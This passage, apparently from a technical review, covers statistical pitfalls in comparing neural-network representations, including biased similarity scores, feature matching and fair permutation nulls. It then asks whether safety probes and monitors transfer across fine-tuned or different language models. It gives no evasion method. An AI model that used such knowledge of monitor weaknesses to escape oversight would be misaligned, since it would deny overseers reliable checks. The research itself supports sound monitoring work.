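The team also matched random sets of features of the same size as the concept categories with each other, and the concept categories scored higher in every case. But a random set of 228 features contains the counterpart of any given feature less than 1% of the time, so nearly all the random pairs are poor matches. A harder test, which the team left to future work, would use the same number of well-correlated pairs drawn from the whole dictionary.

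The remaining checks varied the text, the number of tokens and the dictionary size. None measured how high the scores get after matching and filtering on text that doesn't correspond.

A low score is also hard to interpret without a comparison within one model, because autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds can learn different features. In the GPT-2 experiment, the average feature had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other autoencoders. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites a match rate of about 30% for large autoencoders and found 93.3% for one with 15 features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the features that rarely reappear span subspaces that do reappear. An unmatched feature may therefore mean only that the second autoencoder divided the same subspace differently.

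### A fair null

A fair null gives scrambled data the same opportunities as the real data:

1. Keep the first model's activations in place and put the second model's passages in a new random order. Use the same order for every feature and keep each passage whole.
2. Recompute the correlations between all features and choose the best matches again.
3. Apply every filter again, with the same cut-offs.
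4. Score the surviving decoder vectors with the same settings.
5. Repeat a few hundred times and record both the scores and the number of surviving pairs.

If 5,000 pairs pass the filters on the real text and 3,000 pass on scrambled text, the filters are letting many accidental matches through. To compare the decoder scores at the same n, a researcher can draw random subsets of the real pairs, each the same size as the scrambled set.

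With 32,768 features in each model, every shuffle requires computing about a billion new correlations, which is feasible on a single modern GPU such as the A100 that the original study used.

A stricter permutation test would shuffle the second model's activations only among occurrences of the same token. A feature that detects the word "day" in any context would then keep its match, but a feature that responds to "day" only in legal deadlines would lose it. Feature pairs that match more closely in the real data than after this shuffling share more than a response to the same word. This control is useful because, according to the original study, autoencoders trained on language models with random weights also produce interpretable features, many of which respond to single tokens.

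### What later studies have tested

None of the follow-up studies discussed here has repeated the whole procedure, from matching to decoder scores, on scrambled text. Son and colleagues kept the random pairing, which skips the matching step. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes a shuffled-sentence baseline for features matched across models of different languages, but it is an extended abstract.

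The closest test comes from Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*. They compared about 190 features from each of three models that process video, audio and text, using the features' activations on 13,383 short segments of the sitcom *Friends*. They found the one-to-one matching of features with the highest total correlation, then recomputed the matching for each of 12,044 time shifts of one model's activations.

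The real matches had mean correlations of 0.51 to 0.53, more than 13 times the highest value from any shift, so matching inflation can't explain the result. But the highest shifted value was only about 0.04 partly because each feature had fewer than 200 candidates, so it is weak evidence of how high chance matches would score in a search through 32,768. The team had also selected the features because they followed the same brain recordings, and did not repeat this selection for each shift. Random sets of other features never scored as high as the real matches, so the result doesn't describe the models' features in general. It also applies only to activations, not decoder vectors.

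*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), an older study of individual neurons, used a different null that repeats the search for the best match. It took each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in other GPT-2 models, then subtracted its highest correlation in a randomly rotated version of the same layer. The difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons. A 2025 follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, uses the same baseline to track neurons through training. Because the rotated layer still contains everything the second model represents, this baseline tests whether individual neurons correspond, not whether the models are related.

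Chen, Merullo and colleagues avoid matching. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, they fit a linear map with an offset between two models' activations and use it to transfer an autoencoder's weights. They conclude that small and large models have highly similar representation spaces. Such a map is easier to test fairly, on held-out passages.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) instead train one dictionary for four language models from different families, so feature 500 is the same dictionary entry in every model. The shared features' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separately trained autoencoders, even though the comparison paired each separate feature with its best match. Part of this agreement comes from training, which rewards each model's features for reconstructing the other models' activations.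 But the shared dictionary also explained 96.6% as much variance as separate ones, which would be hard to achieve if the four models represented text in unrelated ways.

A feature that responds to the same text in two models can still do different things in each. Ognev and colleagues scored how features relate to a model's inputs and outputs, and these scores correlated across models at only 0.52 and 0.48 on average. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether the effect of removing a feature carries over to its match in a second autoencoder for the same image model. None of 4,608 randomly permuted pairs passed, but 208 of 512 strong matches at one layer also failed. A developer who wants to reuse a refusal feature from one model would therefore need to test what its match does in the other.

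## How the errors differ and how to run a sound comparison

The errors above have different causes, and correcting one usually doesn't correct the others. In the table, "up" means a score overstates similarity.

| Cause | Effect on the score | Do more inputs cure it? | Does shuffling reveal it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA fits its weights to too few inputs | Up | Yes, once inputs far outnumber features | Yes | More inputs, or fewer directions; new inputs for testing |
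| Ordinary CKA compares each input with itself | Up | Yes | Yes | Debiased CKA |
| Procrustes distance fits a rotation to too few inputs | Up | Yes, but slowly | Yes | Moment estimator, or calibration |
| A recording covers only some of the neurons | Down | No | No | CKA corrected for missing neurons |
| Layers inherit similarity from the inputs | Up | No | No | Deconfounded CKA; untrained networks as a baseline |
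| A few extreme inputs or features dominate | Up or down | No | No | Recompute the score without them |
| Researchers report the highest score over many layers | Up | Mostly | Yes, if each shuffle repeats the search | Layers fixed in advance, or a calibrated maximum |
| Calibration subtracts a threshold that other layers set | Down, by different amounts | Mostly | No | Layers fixed in advance; debiased CKA |
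| Ten neighbors among few inputs test only coarse agreement | Up | No, they test a finer scale | No | Several values of n and k/n |
| Researchers match and filter features before scoring them | Up | Not necessarily | Only if each shuffle repeats the matching | Matching and filtering inside the null |

Shuffling reveals an error only if the error is still there when the inputs no longer match, as chance agreement is.

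Debiasing removes chance agreement but not similarity inherited from the inputs. Deconfounding reduces inherited similarity but keeps the chance baseline.

An untrained baseline can't replace debiasing either. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared two small language models, Qwen2-0.5B and the encoder of FLAN-T5, using 24 pairs of concepts. In the middle layers, untrained versions of the two models had a CKA of 0.81 to 0.82, while the trained models had a CKA of 0.013 to 0.015. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this difference to a few very large activations that dominate CKA in the trained models.

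The chance baseline may account for nearly all of the difference. If the 24 pairs gave 48 inputs, two unrelated layers with a measured effective dimension of 38 would score 0.81, while two unrelated layers that each vary along a single direction would score 0.02. Neighbor overlap has the same chance baseline in both cases, and the overlap was three to six times as high for the trained models as for the untrained ones.

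### Procrustes distance from few inputs

Procrustes distance fits a rotation to the data, so it can overfit as CCA does. Pospisil and colleagues analyze a normalized version, which for centered tables is

similarity = ‖XᵀY‖\* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

The similarity score equals one when a rotation and a rescaling turn one representation into the other, and its population value is zero when no feature of one layer correlates with any feature of the other. The numerator is a sum of singular values, which are never negative, so chance correlations in a finite sample add up instead of canceling.

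For one of the worst cases, the team derived a formula for this error, which implies that two unrelated layers with d features of equal variance have a Procrustes score of about 0.85√(d/n) when n is much larger than d. With 100 features and 10,000 inputs, that is 0.085, compared with 0.01 for ordinary CKA. Halving the Procrustes baseline takes four times as many inputs, while halving the CKA baseline takes twice as many. Under the team's general bounds, keeping the same accuracy when the width doubles could take anywhere from two to four times as many inputs.

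The correction works on the squared singular values λ of the cross-covariance matrix. The numerator needs the sum of √λ, which is hard to estimate, but unbiased estimates exist for the sums of λ, λ² and higher powers. The method therefore approximates √λ with a polynomial in λ and weights the estimated sums by the polynomial's coefficients. A closer approximation has less bias but more variance, and the researcher chooses how much bias to allow. The method also gives confidence intervals that account for the largest possible bias. In simulations, the 95% intervals missed the true value only 2.3% of the time.

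Pospisil and colleagues tested the new estimator on recordings from the visual cortex of mice that had seen about 2,800 photographs twice. To create a true similarity of zero, they compared two groups of 40 neurons that had responded to different photographs. The new estimator was correct on average, while the standard one gave values that were too high. To create a true similarity of one, they compared the same neurons across the two presentations. The standard estimator did better in this test, and the new one's intervals covered almost the whole range from zero to one.

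For different neurons and the same photographs, the new estimate was near 0.5. The interval was too wide to be useful with 400 photographs, but with all 2,800 it ran from about 0.25 to 0.75. The estimator is therefore most useful for checking whether the true similarity behind a moderate Procrustes score could be low. The standard estimator was again too high on small samples from two ResNet-50 image networks, where the true value came from a very large sample. The size of its error depended on the effective dimension, so in a comparison across many networks, differences in dimension could look like differences in similarity.

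### The procedure in order

1. State the claim, and choose a score that ignores only the differences the claim allows. No general ground truth for similarity exists, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, so the claim has to decide. If a developer wants to reuse a classifier without changing it, even a rotation matters. If the developer can fit a linear map first, it doesn't. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, fitted three kinds of map between layers of image classifiers. In all their comparisons, similarity was higher when they allowed scaling as well as rotation, and higher still when they allowed any linear map with an offset.

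2. Fix the layers and the preprocessing before computing any scores. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, read every language model at 60% of its depth, for example. Preprocessing needs the same discipline, since clipping large activations was enough to reverse the size trend in the BLOOMZ models.

3. Report the number of inputs, the width of each layer and its effective dimension. Readers can then work out the chance baseline themselves.

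4. Use a corrected estimator: debiased CKA for complete layers, or the one by Chun and colleagues when neurons are missing.

5. Plot the score against n, using an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the inputs. Debiased CKA should stay roughly level. If a score is still falling at the largest n, its final value is probably too high. Neighbor overlap needs one curve at a fixed k and another at a fixed k/n.

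6. Add three reference scores on the same inputs. Shuffled rows give the score expected by chance, and untrained networks show how much similarity exists before learning. Two training runs of one model that differ only in their random seed give a realistic ceiling.

7. Repeat every selection step inside the null. If the researcher searched over layers, matched features or dropped some of them, each shuffle has to go through the same steps.

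8. Give one interval for the choice of inputs and another for the choice of models.

The usual bootstrap, which draws inputs with replacement, fails for debiased CKA. Two copies of one sentence count as different inputs, so the self-comparisons that debiasing removed come back, and the resampled scores center near the ordinary CKA. A jackknife avoids this by leaving out one input at a time. If sᵢ is the score without input i, and s̄ is the average of these scores, then

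standard error² = ((n − 1)/n) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²

The interval over models must account for pairs that share a model. Alpman and Altun had 30 pairs from only six models, so they resampled the models on each side of the pairs instead of treating the pairs as independent.

Pooling different models can reverse the sign of a correlation. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) examines whether the similarity of a model's embeddings for two languages predicts how well training in one language transfers to the other. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.60 within individual models but −0.18 across the pooled models.

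A claim about models in general also needs evidence from several kinds of input. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) computed CKA among 23 language models on four sets of text. Scores from math word problems agreed relatively poorly with those from Wikipedia articles about which models were similar.

### Inputs that come in groups

Tokens from the same text, repeated presentations of the same picture and questions built from the same template are not independent inputs, so the shuffles should move whole groups, as with CCA. For tokens, a researcher can cut all the texts to the same length and shuffle whole texts, keeping the order of the tokens within each. The jackknife should also leave out one whole text at a time and use the number of texts as n in its formula.

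Debiasing alone doesn't correct for similarity among tokens from the same text. It removes each token's comparison with itself but keeps its comparisons with neighboring tokens, which may be nearly identical to it. Averaging each text into a single row solves this, as does sampling one token per text. Either way, 20,000 tokens from 40 texts become 40 inputs, which is often a more accurate sample size.

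Grouping also matters when testing classifiers. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process, contain the same alarming words as harmful ones. Tsatsos grouped each harmless type with its harmful counterpart, which gave eight groups, and tested on each group after training on the other seven. Any two of these tests share six training groups, so their results are not independent and the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. Tsatsos therefore relied on agreement across four model families and on a separate set of prompts.

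### An invented example

Suppose a researcher compares one layer from each of two language models on 500 sentences, each from a different document. Both layers are 2,048 units wide, and their ordinary CKA is 0.35. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Both layers have a measured effective dimension of 40, so the right chance baseline is 40/499, or about 0.08. If we instead assumed that the activations were noise with equal variance in every direction, the baseline would be 2,048/2,548, or about 0.80, and the two layers would seem far less alike than noise.

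Debiased CKA would be close to (0.35 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08) = 0.29. Its standard deviation between unrelated layers would be √(2/(500 × 497)), or about 0.003, so chance can't explain the score. The error bar for the 0.29 should be wider than this because scores between related layers vary more from sample to sample. The jackknife might give a standard error of 0.02.

The researcher next needs reference scores. Suppose untrained versions of the two models have a debiased CKA of 0.21 on the same sentences, and two training runs of one of the models score 0.62. The trained pair is a little more alike than the untrained pair and much less alike than two runs of the same model. Since the trained and untrained scores come from the same sentences, the researcher should apply the jackknife to the difference between them, 0.08. Repeating the untrained comparison with several random seeds would show how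 much the 0.21 varies.

The last check is to leave out the five sentences with the most extreme activations. If the score fell from 0.29 to 0.12, most of the similarity would come from 1% of the inputs. If it stayed near 0.29, the researcher could report that the two layers arrange ordinary sentences somewhat alike, and slightly more so than untrained layers do. This result still wouldn't show that a particular feature exists in both models.

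### Did fine-tuning change a layer?

A developer who has fine-tuned a model may want to know whether safety tools built for the original still apply. The fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so the columns of the two activation tables begin in the same order. The developer can therefore compare each prompt's activations directly, as well as computing CKA.

CKA ignores rotations, so it can rate two representations as similar even when a probe trained on one fails on the other. Probes are simple classifiers that read a property, such as harmful intent, from a fixed direction in a layer's activations, and many safety tools rely on them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes for a model still in training fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps. A linear map with an offset, fitted to activations from before and after those steps, restored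 the probes in all nine cases. A similarity score that ignores such maps could have stayed high throughout.

Debiasing is especially important when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. With a chance baseline of 0.80, a layer whose true similarity had dropped to 0.70 would still score 0.94. A copy of the model fine-tuned for equally long on unrelated data is a better reference than shuffled rows, which only test whether the two versions are related, and that is already known.

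Tsatsos used a similar control for directions when comparing four base models with two successors of each. One successor was distilled (trained on answers that a stronger model had written), and the other was tuned to follow instructions. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°. But in the distilled models, 38 directions built from labels unrelated to safety had rotated by comparable amounts, so there was no sign that distillation had altered safety in particular.

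The choice of inputs can determine whether two models appear similar. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares versions of one translation model fine-tuned for different languages. In late layers, CKA between these versions was often above 0.95 on the source side but in some cases below 0.20 on the target side. A comparison should therefore include prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data as well as ordinary ones.

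A high score doesn't guarantee unchanged behavior, even when it is computed on relevant inputs. In *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), researchers trained models that accept both text and images to stop giving harmful answers. For one model, LLaVA, training on text alone cut the success rate of attacks through images from 86% to 1%, but CKA for the image representations was still 0.95. The paper concludes that training moved the boundary between answering and refusing without changing the representation much. In the other five combinations of model and experiment, lower CKA went with a larger change in behavior.

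### Will a probe trained on one model work on another?

Almudévar and Ortega studied how similarity relates to function in 58 image classifiers. They used stitching, in which a small trained map feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another. They proved that if each representation can be converted exactly into the other, both support the same tasks. In 12,459 layer comparisons, stitched networks almost always kept more than 95% of their accuracy when similarity was close to one. They often kept that much when similarity was low too, because a task needs only part of what a layer represents.

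Similarity is thus sufficient but not necessary, and it is sufficient only when the match is exact. A map that recovers 95% of the variance may lose the 5% that a probe uses. Stitching also often worked better in one direction than in the other, so a developer has to test the direction they plan to use.

Alpman and Altun tested whether probes transfer between language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted a rotation between two models using 600 unlabeled neutral sentences, then used it to carry over probes for properties such as whether a prompt is harmful. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The best kind of probe kept 94 to 99.5% of its advantage over guessing on three tasks that depend only on the prompt, and 86% on judging whether statements are true.

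Transfer was worse for sycophancy, where the probe predicts whether the model will change its answer to please the user. The AUC of a logistic regression probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because the models change their answers on different questions, so a probe that correctly predicts one model's behavior can be wrong about another's.

The team also tried five other ways of mapping one model onto another. All five fitted the neutral sentences better than the rotation did (average cosine of 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.60) but transferred probes worse (median AUC of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88). One reason is that a map can fit well by concentrating on high-variance directions. A quarter of the directions held 97% of the variance in the neutral sentences, but about 40% of the squared weight of the probe for math problems lay in the other three quarters.

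This is good evidence against choosing a map by how well it fits. It doesn't settle whether probes transfer better between more similar models, because it compared maps for the same pairs of models.

Across models, Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle of rotation and the success of transfer. Probes applied unchanged to the eight successors gained or lost at most 0.03 in AUC on XSTest, so there was little variation to predict. In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, CKA was a significant predictor in only two of nine conditions, both involving the same model. That study concerns transfer between languages, so it is only indirect evidence about probes.

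Other studies also find that transfer depends on the task. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, which lets a probe work on other models without a map between the models. A probe that predicts from a partial solution whether a model will solve a math problem reached an AUC of 0.78 on other models, about 0.04 below the same kind of probe trained on the target model. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes transferred reasonably well between two small Pythia models on most data sets, but not on those about code and language. Retraining the probe on the same features restored its accuracy, so the larger model did represent the information.

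Changing a model's behavior seems harder than reading its activations. Cárdenas Piepereit trained networks to convert one language model's activations into another's. For three pairs of models, the converted activations could be matched to the right question out of 20 in 45 to 50% of cases. Inserting them into the second model while it generated text had a detectable effect in only one pair, and that result is based on 30 trials.

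It is safest to test the transferred probe on labeled examples from the new model and compare it with a probe trained on that model. The alarm threshold needs a separate check because it can fail even when the model stays the same. In Tsatsos's tests, a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second test set. The labels collected for such a test may also be enough to train a new probe, which would make the transfer unnecessary. In Alpman and Altun's experiments, a new probe matched the transferred one after training on 57 labeled examples for math problems, and on about 20 or fewer for the other three main tasks.
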